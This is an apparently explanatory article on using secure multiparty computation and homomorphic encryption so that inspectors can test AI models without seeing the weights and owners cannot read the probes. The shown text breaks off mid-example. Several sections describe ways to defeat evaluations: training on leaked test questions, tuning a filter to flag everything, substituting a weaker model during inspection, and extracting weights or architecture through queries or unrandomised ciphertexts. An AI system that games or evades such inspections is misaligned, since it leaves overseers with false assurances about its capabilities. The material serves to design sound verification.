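# Secure multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption for mutually private inspection of AI models

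## What must each side hide when one party inspects another's model?

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) and fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) are cryptographic methods for computing on data while keeping it secret. In MPC, several parties jointly compute a function of their private inputs and learn only the agreed output. In FHE, one party encrypts its data and another computes on it without decrypting it. Andrew Yao introduced the idea of secure computation in 1982. Danish farmers have since used MPC to auction sugar-beet contracts, and Boston employers have used it to pool salary figures for a study of pay gaps.

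A newer use would be inspecting AI models. An outside inspector wants to test a model that belongs to a company or a state, its owner. The inspector applies probes, which may be prompts, scoring rules or measurements on the model's internal values. The owner guards the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. An inspection is mutually private if the owner does not learn the probes and the inspector does not learn the weights, beyond what the agreed result reveals.

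The two usual ways of testing a model each protect only one side's secrets. In the more common one, the inspector sends prompts through an interface that the owner runs, and the owner's machines receive them as plain text. Some owners offer "zero data retention", a promise to keep no record. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, found it unclear whether such terms apply to outside inspections, or whether anyone could check that an owner followed them. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, ran OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set.

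The other way is for the owner to hand over the weights, so that the inspector can run the model on its own machines. Owners rarely agree to this. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), who describe a pilot with secure hardware in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside inspector that has received unencrypted frontier weights in order to protect a benchmark. Most inspections are voluntary, and an owner that dislikes the terms can refuse, so in practice the inspector gives up its secrets. Bucknall and colleagues add that a badly drafted legal duty to submit to inspection could reverse this imbalance and put the weights at risk.

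### What a language model computes

Any private inspection has to reproduce the arithmetic that a language model performs on a prompt. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers with thousands of entries in a large model. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, often many dozens.

Each layer has two main steps. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To score how relevant an earlier token is to a given token, the layer multiplies the given token's query by the earlier token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The softmax function turns the scores z₁, z₂, … into positive fractions that sum to one, by dividing each exp(zᵢ) by the sum of all the exp(zⱼ). The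 layer then adds up the values, weighted by these fractions. In the second step, called feed-forward, the layer multiplies each token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix.

The model's intermediate vectors, called activations, depend on both the prompt and the weights. The owner can therefore learn something about the prompt from them, and the inspector can learn something about the weights, so a private protocol has to hide activations from both parties.

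After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by one more matrix to get a next-token score for each token in the vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries or more. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Processing the whole prompt is called prefill, and producing output tokens one at a time is called decoding. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes through every layer.

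Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 17 million weights, and multiplying a token's vector by it takes one multiplication per weight. Softmax, the nonlinear functions and the steps that rescale the vectors take up a small share of the arithmetic in ordinary use. They account for a much larger share of the work in a private computation, because the cryptographic methods handle sums and products much more easily than exponentials, divisions and comparisons.

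### A definition of the problem

Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict with sets. The model owner M has information I_M, and the evaluator E, here the inspector, has information I_E. Each side has a private set, P_M or P_E, which is the part of its own information that it wants to keep from the other. Each also has a required set, R_M or R_E, which is the part of the other side's information that it may demand for the inspection, so R_E lies within I_M and R_M lies within I_E. A privacy problem exists if P_M ∩ R_E is not empty, meaning that the inspector requires something the owner wants to hide, or if P_E ∩ R_M is not empty, meaning that the owner requires something the inspector wants to hide. If both intersections are non-empty, the privacy problem is mutual.

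"Information" here covers access to models and datasets, as well as assurances, such as a guarantee that the tested model is the one the owner has deployed.

Suppose that a state wants to find out whether a rival's model could help someone build a biological weapon. The sets might look like this:

| | Keeps private | Requires from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Owner (the rival state) | P_M: weights, architecture, training methods, any version without safeguards | R_M: assurance that the probes stay within the agreed subject and do not serve to copy the model |
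| Inspector (the testing state) | P_E: questions that draw on classified knowledge, the scoring rule | R_E: answers from a version without safeguards, next-token scores, assurance that this is the deployed model |

The version without safeguards falls in both P_M and R_E. A model with safety training will refuse most questions about weapons, and the inspector learns little from those refusals about what the model could do if someone removed that training. The overlap between P_E and R_M is less direct. Bucknall and colleagues concede that an owner may not need to read the questions themselves. But the owner does need to know that the inspector is staying within bounds, and the obvious way to find out is to watch what the inspector asks.

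Neither demand has to be met in full. The inspector doesn't need to see the weights if it can trust the results computed from them, and the owner doesn't need to see the questions if it can trust that they stay within a limit. Cryptography is useful to the extent that both parties will accept such guarantees in place of full access.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that countries could test each other's models to confirm that all of them are keeping an agreement to advance slowly. Test results would measure progress more directly than a cap on computing power does. Scher and Thiergart also warn that outside testing today relies almost entirely on trust that developers are not acting as adversaries, an assumption that fails between rivals with the resources of a state. Inspecting each other's models would demand much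 more of the United States and China than the channel for handling AI-related incidents they agreed to set up in September 2026, reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

### Why the inspector wants secrecy

The most familiar worry is that the test questions will end up in the owner's training data, in which case a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. They also cite Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), who showed that leaks inflate scores more when more material leaks and when the model is larger. This can happen by accident if a stored log is included in a later training run. But owners do have a motive to make their results look better. One frontier laboratory tried 27 private variants of its models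 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the top scorer.

An owner that knows only the method can still tailor the model's behaviour to it. For example, if an inspector tests a filter for harmful messages and counts only the share of harmful messages it catches, the owner can get a perfect score by making the filter flag everything. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation, software in certain cars used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect an official test, and made the emission controls underperform at other times. These inputs precisely matched the published test procedure, and Bucknall and colleagues think it plausible that Volkswagen could not have built the software without knowing the procedure in such detail.

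The Volkswagen comparison only partly supports hiding the probes. Volkswagen's cars were in other people's hands and had to detect the test on their own. The owner of an AI model normally knows when an inspection is happening and controls the system throughout. Hiding the probes stops the owner from preparing answers to them, but the owner can still substitute a less harmful model during the inspection.

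Some questions are also dangerous to reveal, because a serious test of a model's knowledge of cyberattacks or weapons may contain the information that the inspector hopes the model lacks. A rival state that obtained the questions would learn what the inspector's experts know and which threats they take seriously.

### Why the owner wants secrecy

A model's owner may want to hide its weights because they are expensive to produce and easy to copy. Estimates from 2024 already put the training cost of the leading models in the tens of millions of dollars, and anyone who obtains the weights can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. The architecture (the number, size and type of the layers) is valuable too. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements, including new architectures, halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months.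 They also list training methods, training data and the design of the safeguards as things an owner may want to hide. Secrecy about training data can also shield an owner from copyright claims.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published findings in November that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. Extraction does not require the weights, because a developer can train its own model on another model's answers. An inspector allowed unlimited questions could therefore copy much of what makes the model valuable. Encrypting the questions makes this harder to notice, so an owner that cannot read them will want a firm cap on their number and on how much information each result contains.

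### Should the tests be secret at all?

Some people would object to hiding the inspector's methods, because if nobody outside can examine them, nobody can tell whether the inspection was any good. Bucknall and colleagues call this argument compelling, but reply that openness comes in degrees. An accreditation body could examine inspectors and approve those that meet a standard. Disclosure could also depend on the subject, with tests that touch on national security kept private and others made public.

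A dispute in Washington shows why it matters who sees the rules. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics. The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large AI companies had already read the framework, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. This is close to the worst combination, because the public cannot judge the rules and some of the firms under review can prepare for them. A government can publish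 a framework while keeping the test questions secret.

Others argue that the owner should see the inspector's methods because owners often know best how to draw out what their models can do, and so can help. After ARC, an evaluation group now named METR, audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about the approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept a trade-off between effectiveness and independence. They propose giving the inspector more access and more information about the model, without the inspector sharing its methods in return. The inspector may then spend time rediscovering what the owner already knew, but they think independence may well be worth that time.

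An owner's offer to help improve the test is unpersuasive between rival states, because an owner that knows the method well enough to improve it also knows enough to defeat it. The demand for scrutiny is harder to answer, because a state that fails a secret test cannot check the verdict. An accreditation body would solve this only if both states trusted it.

### The trusted third party

A neutral intermediary would settle most of these conflicts. The owner would give it the weights, the inspector would give it the probes, and it would run the test and announce the result. Bucknall and colleagues consider a real intermediary and expect political difficulty, because owners would have to cede control and someone would have to ensure the intermediary was unbiased. For rival states, Scher and Thiergart discuss a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, but building one is itself a large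 task.

Cryptographers judge a protocol by comparing it with a trusted intermediary. In the ideal process that Canetti describes in *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols*, all parties give their inputs to a trusted party, which evaluates the function and gives each of them its portion of the result. A real protocol, in which the parties only exchange messages with each other, is secure if a cheating party can achieve no more than it could in the ideal process. To prove this for a curious inspector, a cryptographer shows that someone who had only the inspector's probes and the agreed result could produce a convincing imitation of every message the inspector receives. The inspector therefore cannot learn more about the weights from the messages than from the probes and the result.

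Even the ideal process has gaps. The trusted party computes with whatever it receives, so an owner can submit a weaker model than the one it deploys. The result may also reveal too much. Suppose the parties agree that the inspector will receive complete lists of next-token scores, which make its statistics more precise. The model computes each list of about 100,000 scores from a vector of only a few thousand numbers. By collecting enough lists and counting how many are linearly independent, the inspector can work out the vector's length, a detail of the architecture that the owner may want to hide. Bucknall and colleagues suggest guarding against such attacks with legal agreements or with software that detects the pattern of queries. Rival states could not rely much on the agreements, and the software would have to work on queries that the owner cannot read.

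The computation and communication a protocol needs depend heavily on the behaviour it must withstand. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from the messages it receives, while a malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way. Some protocols also assume non-collusion, meaning that certain participants, such as the operators of two separate servers, do not pool what they receive. Two companies with a contract and reputations to protect might accept semi-honest security, but rival states would have to guard against malicious parties and would struggle to find a server operator that both believed to be independent.

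## How does secure multiparty computation run a model that neither side can see whole?

Most MPC systems for language models use additive secret sharing, which splits each secret number into random-looking pieces called secret shares. The parties first agree on a modulus, the number at which counting starts again from zero. Suppose the modulus is 101, so that every value is a whole number from 0 to 100. To share a weight of 7, the owner draws a random number, say 60, and subtracts it from 7 to get −53, which is 48 modulo 101. The owner keeps the 60 and gives the inspector the 48. The two shares add up to 108, which is 7 modulo 101.

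The inspector learns nothing about the weight from the 48, because every weight from 0 to 100 matches exactly one value of the missing share, and the owner was equally likely to draw any of those values. More computing power would not help the inspector, whereas ordinary encryption is secure only as long as nobody can solve the mathematical problem behind it.

The parties can add shared secrets without communicating. The inspector splits its input of 5 into shares of 30 for the owner and 76 for itself. The owner adds its two shares, 60 + 30 = 90, and the inspector adds 48 + 76 = 124, which is 23 modulo 101. The new shares sum to 90 + 23 = 113, which is 12 modulo 101, the sum of 7 and 5. Multiplying a secret by a number that both parties know also requires no communication, because each party multiplies its own share by that number.

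### Multiplying two secrets

Multiplying the weight by the input is harder. In shares, the multiplication is (60 + 48) × (30 + 76), which expands into four products. Two of them, 60 × 76 and 48 × 30, each combine one of the owner's shares with one of the inspector's, so neither party can compute them without seeing the other's share.

Donald Beaver's 1991 solution is to prepare random material in advance. A Beaver triple consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product c. Each party holds a share of each number, but neither knows the numbers. This preparation is the offline phase, and the computation on the real inputs is the online phase.

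Let the triple be (3, 4, 12). Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of the weight, and its share of b from its share of the input. The parties then exchange the results, which reveals two differences: 7 − 3 = 4 and 5 − 4 = 1. The weight is therefore a + 4 and the input is b + 1, and their product is

(a + 4) × (b + 1) = c + 4b + 1a + 4×1 = 12 + 4×4 + 1×3 + 4×1 = 35.

The parties never see the values a = 3, b = 4 and c = 12 used in this sum. Each applies the formula to its own shares of them, and only the owner adds the final 4×1.

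| | Owner's share | Inspector's share | Total modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 60 | 48 | 7 |
| Input | 30 | 76 | 5 |
| a | 90 | 14 | 3 |
| b | 55 | 50 | 4 |
| c | 20 | 93 | 12 |
| Weight − a (both parties see the total) | 71 | 34 | 4 |
| Input − b (both parties see the total) | 76 | 26 | 1 |
| Product | 31 | 4 | 35 |

The two differences are harmless because a and b are random, so a difference of 4 could come from any weight. But a triple can safely be used for only one multiplication. If the parties reused this one for a weight of 20, they would see a difference of 17. Subtracting 4 from 17 would then show them that the second weight is 13 larger than the first.

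Real weights are fractions, and real systems use a much larger modulus. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024), a two-party system for language models, multiplies every number by 4,096 and rounds it, and uses moduli of about 2⁵⁰ for all but the smallest model. The product of two such numbers carries the factor of 4,096 twice, so the parties have to divide by 4,096 once, a step called truncation. Many earlier systems had each party divide its own share, which takes almost no work. Gupta and colleagues avoid this shortcut because later research showed that it fails the standard definition of security. Their secure version has to compare hidden numbers, which takes far more work than adding them.

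### From one product to a transformer layer

The same method works on whole matrices. The offline phase supplies a random matrix A, a random matrix B and their product C, and the parties reveal the weight matrix minus A and the input matrix minus B. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a 128-token prompt, the product takes about 2.1 billion multiplications. With a separate triple for each multiplication, the parties would reveal over 4 billion differences. With a single matrix triple, they reveal about 17 million masked weights and half a million masked inputs, in one round of messages. They can also reuse the masked weights for later prompts, as long as each prompt gets a fresh B and a matching C.

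A private run of the model starts with the inspector splitting its text into tokens, which requires the owner's vocabulary. The parties then need to look up the vector for each token, but the tokens are secret and the table of vectors belongs to the owner. They can do the lookup as a multiplication. The inspector writes each token as a long list of zeros with a single one at the token's position, and the parties multiply the secret-shared list by the secret-shared table. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026), a cost comparison of MPC and FHE, leaves large private tables out of its measurements, so the published figures may understate this step.

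Inside a layer, three matrix multiplications turn the shared vectors into shares of the queries, keys and values. The attention scores are products of queries and keys, which are both secret and change with every prompt, so the parties cannot reuse anything they masked earlier. The parties then compute the softmax, use another matrix multiplication to add up the weighted values, and pass the result through the feed-forward step. Each stage takes and produces shares, so neither party sees an activation. At the end, the owner sends the inspector its shares of the agreed result, and the inspector adds them to its own.

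### Why the small steps cost the most

Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*. They found that a matrix multiplication takes a single round of messages, while softmax, the activation functions and normalisation (which rescales the vectors between steps) take many rounds and account for most of the overhead. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS*, cite one MPC baseline in which these steps took more than 85% of the running time.

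The main reason is that they require comparisons. An ordinary processor compares two numbers in one instruction, but a single share does not show whether the secret is positive. Numbers above 50 can stand for negative ones, so that 94 means −7. If the owner's share is 60, the secret is 7 when the inspector's share is 48 and −7 when it is 34. The parties must therefore compute the sign from both shares without revealing the number.

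Softmax has many such steps. Software first subtracts the largest score from all the others to keep the exponentials within range. Finding the largest of k hidden scores takes k − 1 comparisons. Gupta and colleagues arrange these like a knockout tournament, which takes 14 rounds of messages for 128 scores. Picking the highest of 100,000 next-token scores this way would take 34 rounds. The parties still have to compute the exponentials, add them up and divide.

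Activation functions are simpler, but the model evaluates them far more often. GELU, a common one, nearly equals the larger of its input x and 0. Gupta and colleagues compute that value and subtract a small correction. The correction vanishes when x is outside the range from −4 to 4, so they can look it up in a table of 256 entries. The whole step takes five to seven rounds. The parties can process many values in the same rounds, but each value adds to the data they exchange. On a 128-token prompt, the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 evaluates SiLU, a close relative of GELU, about 45 million times. It also computes 131,072 softmaxes and 8,192 reciprocal square roots for normalisation.

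Some designers avoid the functions that are slow to compute securely. MPCFormer, one of the systems that Li and colleagues survey, replaces GELU with 0.125x² + 0.25x + 0.5 and the exponential with a square, then retrains the model to recover the lost accuracy. This suits an inspector poorly, because the retrained model is no longer the one the owner deploys. Das and colleagues class 14 of their 62 systems as running a modified model, 40 as approximating the original and only 7 as exact. A good approximation may be close enough for most tests. At predicting the last word of a passage, Llama 2 scored 69.92% under Sigma and 70.17% in ordinary software.

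### Two ways to compare hidden numbers

One way to find the sign of a secret number is to convert its shares into XOR shares of its bits. For each bit of the secret, each party holds one bit, and the two are equal if the secret bit is 0 and different if it is 1. To make this conversion, each party splits the bits of its own share between the two sides, and together they add the two hidden numbers in binary. The top bit of the sum is the sign. Each party can do some steps of the addition alone, but whenever they multiply two hidden bits, they need randomness prepared in advance and have to exchange messages. Because the carries depend on one another, even a well-designed circuit needs several rounds of communication. The parties then have to convert the answer back into ordinary shares.

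Function secret sharing (FSS) moves most of this work into the offline phase. Whoever prepares the randomness picks a random mask r and generates two keys that together encode the instruction "subtract r, then test the sign". Each party receives one key and a share of r, and neither key alone reveals r. During the inspection, the parties reveal x + r, which reveals nothing about x. For example, if x = 7 and r = 50, both parties see only 57. Each party then evaluates its own key on that number without sending anything, and the two outputs are shares of the answer.

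Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KORD*, describe how such keys work. The simplest keys encode a function that is zero everywhere except at one hidden input. Each party starts with its own random seed at the top of a binary tree and moves down one level for each bit of the public number, expanding the seed into new ones. Both keys contain the same correction for each level. When the public number's path leaves the hidden input's path, the correction makes the two parties' seeds equal, so their outputs cancel. If the paths match to the last bit, the seeds still differ, and a final correction turns the difference into shares of the function's value. Comparisons can use the same kind of tree with one more correction at each level.

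Even the simplest of these keys for a 32-bit number takes about 540 bytes by Peng and colleagues' formula, while the number itself takes 4 bytes. The table compares the two methods on BERT-Base, a small language model with 110 million parameters, for one input of 128 tokens.

| | Binary conversion | Function secret sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Round trips online | about 2,500 | about 450 |
| Data sent online | 8.3 GB, or about 3 GB in an optimised version | 1.0 GB |
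| Offline material | under 1 GB | 16.8 GB |

Gupta and colleagues measured the 8.3, 1.0 and 16.8 gigabytes, using CrypTen, an established system, for binary conversion. The other figures follow from the running times that Huang and colleagues report for networks of different speed and delay. Counting both phases, FSS sends two to four times as much data as binary conversion, but nearly all of it before the inspection starts. It also needs far fewer round trips, which helps when the two sides are in distant countries, where each round trip may take about a tenth of a second.

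The keys grow with the size of the model. For a single pass over 128 tokens, Gupta and colleagues needed 255 gigabytes of keys for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 419 gigabytes for the 13-billion-parameter version. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) have since made the keys of such systems 20% to 24% smaller, but they are still very large.

The parties cannot reuse the keys, for the same reason they cannot reuse a Beaver triple. Each key works with only one mask, and if two secrets had the same mask, subtracting one revealed number from the other would give the exact difference between the secrets. Every prompt and every further token of the answer therefore needs a new set of keys.

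This is less of a problem for an inspection than for a commercial service, because the parties can agree on the number and length of the probes beforehand and prepare exactly that many keys. The stock of keys also sets the firm limit the owner wants on how many probes the inspector can run.

### Who prepares the randomness?

The two parties can multiply their secret numbers without a third party. One method is oblivious transfer, in which a sender offers two messages and a receiver takes one without revealing which or learning the other. Suppose the owner holds the number 3 and the inspector holds a secret bit. The owner draws a random number, say 20, and offers the messages 20 and 23. The inspector takes 20 if its bit is 0 and 23 if its bit is 1, and the owner keeps −20 as its share. The two shares add up to 3 times the bit. By repeating this for every binary digit, the parties can multiply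 numbers of any size.

*Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists other tools for two parties. Homomorphic encryption can handle the matrix multiplications, and garbled circuits can handle the other steps. In a garbled circuit, one party scrambles a whole circuit and the other evaluates it without learning the values inside.

Without outside help, the two parties have to send each other much more data. Iron, an early two-party system, sent 281 gigabytes to run BERT-Base once, according to Li and colleagues. Later designs send much less. Das and colleagues report 5.6 gigabytes per token for BumbleBee, a two-party system that ran a model with 7 billion parameters. FSS keys remain particularly difficult to make, because two parties who build a key together have to interact at every level of the tree. When Peng and colleagues reproduced the best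 existing method, each party sent about 80 kilobytes, in hundreds of messages, to make a single key for a 16-bit number.

Many systems, including Sigma, use a dealer instead. The dealer generates the triples or keys, sends each party its half and takes no further part. It receives neither the weights nor the prompts, but it knows every mask. In the example modulo 101, the dealer knows that a is 3 and b is 4. If it also learns the revealed differences, 4 and 1, it can add them to the masks to recover the weight, 7, and the input, 5. Both parties see these differences, so an owner that colludes with the dealer learns the prompts, and an inspector that colludes with the dealer learns the weights. For the same reason, neither party can be the dealer.

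A third arrangement uses three servers throughout. The parties split each secret into three shares that add up to it, and each server holds a different two of the three. To multiply two secrets, the servers need all nine products of a share of one with a share of the other. For each product, some server holds both shares, so the servers can do the work locally, without triples, and then exchange one short round of messages. *Puma* (2023) used this method to run the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. However, any two servers together hold all three shares, so if two collude, they can reconstruct the weights, the prompts and all the intermediate values.

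### Could rival states agree on a dealer?

These systems were mostly designed for companies and their customers. A dealer or third server between the United States and China would have to keep out two intelligence services with strong reasons to break in. A neutral government or international body might be willing to run it, but good faith would not be enough if either state could steal its records.

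The victim also couldn't detect collusion from the protocol, because it would see the same messages and the same result as in an honest inspection. Either party can store the masked numbers it saw, and if it obtains the dealer's masks, even ten years later, it can read the other side's secrets.

In one respect, a dealer is easier to accept than the trusted intermediary of the ideal process, because it never holds the weights or the probes and can finish its work before the inspection begins. Two states could perhaps build a dealer machine together, run it offline under joint guard, carry away the keys on disks and destroy it. Each would still have to be sure that the other had not hidden a transmitter in the machine or weakened its random numbers.

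Peng and colleagues, who work at China's National University of Defense Technology, propose replacing the dealer with a pair of special chips, one at each party's site. The chips verify each other once and agree on a secret seed, after which they can produce each key with a single exchange of messages. But each chip reconstructs the secret values behind the keys, so anyone who breaks open either chip obtains the keys and masks of both sides. Peng and colleagues accept that a party unable to check the remote chip has no recourse. Between rival states, each party's secrets would depend on a chip in the other's building, where the other side's engineers could try to break into it undisturbed.

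For rival states, the most credible arrangement is two parties with no dealer and no helper, even though it is the slowest. It would also have to protect against a party that breaks the rules, but Das and colleagues found that 55 of the 62 systems assume semi-honest parties and only 4 allow for malicious ones.

### What stays visible

MPC hides the numbers in a computation but normally not its structure. Both parties run the same program, so both need to know which operations come next and how large the matrices are. Das and colleagues note that model privacy in this field usually means privacy of the weights alone, while the architecture, matrix dimensions and input length remain visible. An owner that regards its architecture as a trade secret would have to disclose it or disguise it with dummy layers, each of which would take as much computation as a real layer.

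The owner also learns something about the inspector's prompts: how many tokens each contains, how many arrive together and how much data crosses the network. The inspector can hide the lengths by padding every prompt to the same size, but this adds a lot of traffic because the number of attention scores grows with the square of the length. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, Sigma sent 0.8 gigabytes for 128 tokens and 16 gigabytes for 1,024, so padding a 128-token prompt to 1,024 tokens would multiply the traffic by about 20.

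The length of the answer can reveal even more. The owner takes part in the pass for every token, so an answer that stops after 20 tokens suggests that the model refused the request. The parties can hide the answer's length by always running a fixed number of passes. If they also follow the same steps for every input of a given length, the time taken reveals little beyond that length.

### Where the weights go

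Some private inference systems do not hide the model's weights. Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public by default and protect only the user's input, so their system's overhead does not carry over directly to an inspection that must also hide the weights. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 49 protect both the input and the model.

In several of these arrangements, a disguised copy of the weights leaves the owner's premises. With three outside servers, the owner sends shares of the whole model to machines it does not control. In Sigma, each party sends its private inputs to the other in masked form. The weights count as the owner's inputs, so the inspector receives a masked copy of every weight. For a model with 7 billion parameters at 48 bits each, this copy is about 42 gigabytes. Gupta and colleagues report only 12 gigabytes of communication for a pass through such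 a model, so their figure appears to leave out this first transfer.

The masked copy is useless by itself, for the same reason that no one can work out the weight of 7 from the share of 48 alone. The masks must be random, and whoever generated them must keep them secret or destroy them. To save space, software often expands the masks from a short random seed. The protection is then only as strong as the expansion method, and a thief needs to steal only the seed. The owner cannot take the copy back, so if the masks ever leak, the inspector can recover the model.

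Some owners and governments may refuse to release even a masked copy of the weights. They can use a two-party design that does the matrix multiplications under homomorphic encryption. The inspector's side sends encrypted numbers to the owner, which multiplies them by weights that never leave its own machines.

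## How does homomorphic encryption let the owner answer questions it cannot read?

With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), the owner can run the whole model on an encrypted prompt, not only the matrix multiplications. The inspector generates a secret key, encrypts the prompt and sends it to the owner. The owner computes on the encrypted prompt using its unencrypted weights and returns an encrypted answer that only the inspector can decrypt. *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques* (2025) uses this arrangement for a small two-layer network. The client (the inspector) also sends the server (the owner) a public key and some evaluation keys, which the server needs for certain operations on encrypted data but cannot use to decrypt anything.

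Homomorphic encryption has some advantages over MPC for an inspection. The two sides exchange messages only at the beginning and end of a computation, so the distance between them hardly matters, and they need no dealer or third server. The owner also runs the program alone, so it doesn't have to tell the inspector how many layers the model has or how large its matrices are. As in MPC, the owner can still tell roughly how long an unpadded prompt is.

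### A worked example

Suppose that all arithmetic is modulo 10,007 and the inspector's secret key is 5. To encrypt the number 4, the inspector first multiplies it by 100, which leaves room for a small error. It then draws a random number, 1234, and a small random error called noise, here 2. The ciphertext is a pair of numbers:

(1234, −1234 × 5 + 400 + 2) = (1234, 4239) modulo 10,007.

To decrypt, the inspector multiplies the first number by the key and adds the second. This gives 1234 × 5 + 4239 = 10,409, which is 402 modulo 10,007. Dividing by 100 and rounding gives 4.

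The owner has a weight of 3 and multiplies both numbers in the encrypted pair by it. The result is (3702, 2710), because 3 × 4239 is 12,717, which is 2710 modulo 10,007. The inspector decrypts this to 3702 × 5 + 2710 = 21,220, which is 1206 modulo 10,007, and divides by 100 to get about 12. The owner has multiplied 4 by 3 without seeing the 4. It can also add two encrypted numbers by adding their pairs entry by entry. This lets it compute weighted sums, and a matrix multiplication consists of weighted sums.

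Anyone could break this example by trying all 10,007 possible keys. A real key is a list of tens of thousands of numbers.

### How the inspector could recover the weights

The encryption hides the prompt from the owner but not the weights from the inspector. The inspector chose the 1234 and the noise of 2 itself, so when (3702, 2710) comes back, it can work out that the weight is 3, either because 3702 is 3 × 1234 or because the noise has grown from 2 to 6.

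With only one weight, the inspector could have found the 3 anyway by dividing the answer, 12, by its input, 4. But real answers combine many weights, so the ciphertext contains more information than the answer. Suppose the inspector also encrypts 7 as (2000, 706), with a noise of −1, and the owner's second weight is 2. The owner returns (7702, 4122), which decrypts to 2604, or about 26. From this answer, the inspector learns only that 4 times the first weight plus 7 times the second is 26. The weights could be 3 and 2, 10 and −2, or −4 and 6. The first number in the ciphertext gives the inspector a second equation: 1234 times the first weight plus 2000 times the second is 7702 modulo 10,007. Of the three pairs, only 3 and 2 satisfy it.

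To prevent this, the owner adds a fresh encryption of zero, which it can make from the inspector's public key and its own random numbers. If it adds (5000, 5052), which encrypts zero with a noise of 31, then (3702, 2710) becomes (8702, 7762). The inspector decrypts this to 1237, still about 12. The first number is no longer 3 × 1234, and the inspector cannot tell how much of the total noise of 37 came from the weight.

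A noise of 31 would be too small in practice. If the owner draws the added noise from the range −40 to 40, a total of 45 can occur only if the computation itself contributed at least 5, so the inspector would sometimes learn something. To reduce that chance to one in a trillion, the owner has to add noise about a trillion times larger than the noise it wants to hide. This technique, called noise flooding, is meant to provide circuit privacy, which means that a returned ciphertext reveals nothing about the computation except its result. Hwang (2025) points out in *Practical TFHE Ciphertext Sanitization for Oblivious Circuit Evaluation* that the security of homomorphic encryption does not by itself provide this property.

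Flooding is a particular problem in CKKS, the FHE scheme that most encrypted language models use. Exact schemes round the noise away at decryption, as the inspector did when it turned 1206 into 12. CKKS works with approximate numbers, so the noise stays in the last digits of the answer. Kluczniak and Santato (2025) showed that the noise needed for circuit privacy in such schemes grows exponentially with the desired level of security, which reduces precision. Flooding by a factor of a trillion, or about 2⁴⁰, loses about 40 binary digits of precision. To keep 12 accurate binary digits, the owner would have to run the whole computation to about 52. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, aim for 12 in their encrypted version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

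The problem is easier if the agreed result is a yes or a no. If the encrypted value x is close to 0 or 1, the owner can bring it even closer by computing 3x² − 2x³. This turns 0.99 into 0.9997, and a few repetitions leave very little error to hide. Only these last steps need the higher precision.

A protocol with added noise may still not meet the standard definition of security. *Provably Secure Approximate Computation Protocols from CKKS* (2025) shows that a simple protocol with noise meets the definition when only one party has a private input. When both parties have private inputs, as in an inspection, a protocol in which each adds its own noise meets only a relaxed version of the definition.

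Published language-model systems mostly leave circuit privacy aside because they are designed to protect a customer's prompt. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) names two constraints that govern the design of such systems, few multiplications in sequence and few expensive operations, but does not include hiding the weights. Park and colleagues' detailed description of their Llama 2 computation has no step that re-randomises the answer. Anyone who adapted one of these systems for inspections would have to add circuit privacy, which would require more computation.

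### How CKKS handles thousands of numbers at once

CKKS replaces each number in the example's ciphertext with a polynomial, typically one with 65,536 coefficients. The encryption formula stays the same, so the ciphertext consists of a random polynomial a and the polynomial −a × s + message + noise, where s is the secret key. When the owner multiplies two polynomials, it replaces X⁶⁵⁵³⁶ with −1, which keeps the product to 65,536 coefficients.

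A ciphertext of this size holds 32,768 numbers in positions called slots. The inspector uses a variant of the Fourier transform to convert its list of numbers into a polynomial. Adding or multiplying two such polynomials adds or multiplies the lists slot by slot, so one operation handles all 32,768 numbers. The only other basic operation is rotation, which shifts the whole list by some number of slots.

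The owner can multiply a matrix by an encrypted vector by working along the matrix's diagonals. A diagonal that reaches the right edge continues from the left edge. *Network and Compiler Optimizations for Efficient Linear Algebra Kernels* (Garimella, Neda and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a matrix whose rows are (1, 2, 3, 4), (5, 6, 7, 8), (9, 10, 11, 12) and (13, 14, 15, 16), and the vector (1, 2, 3, 4).

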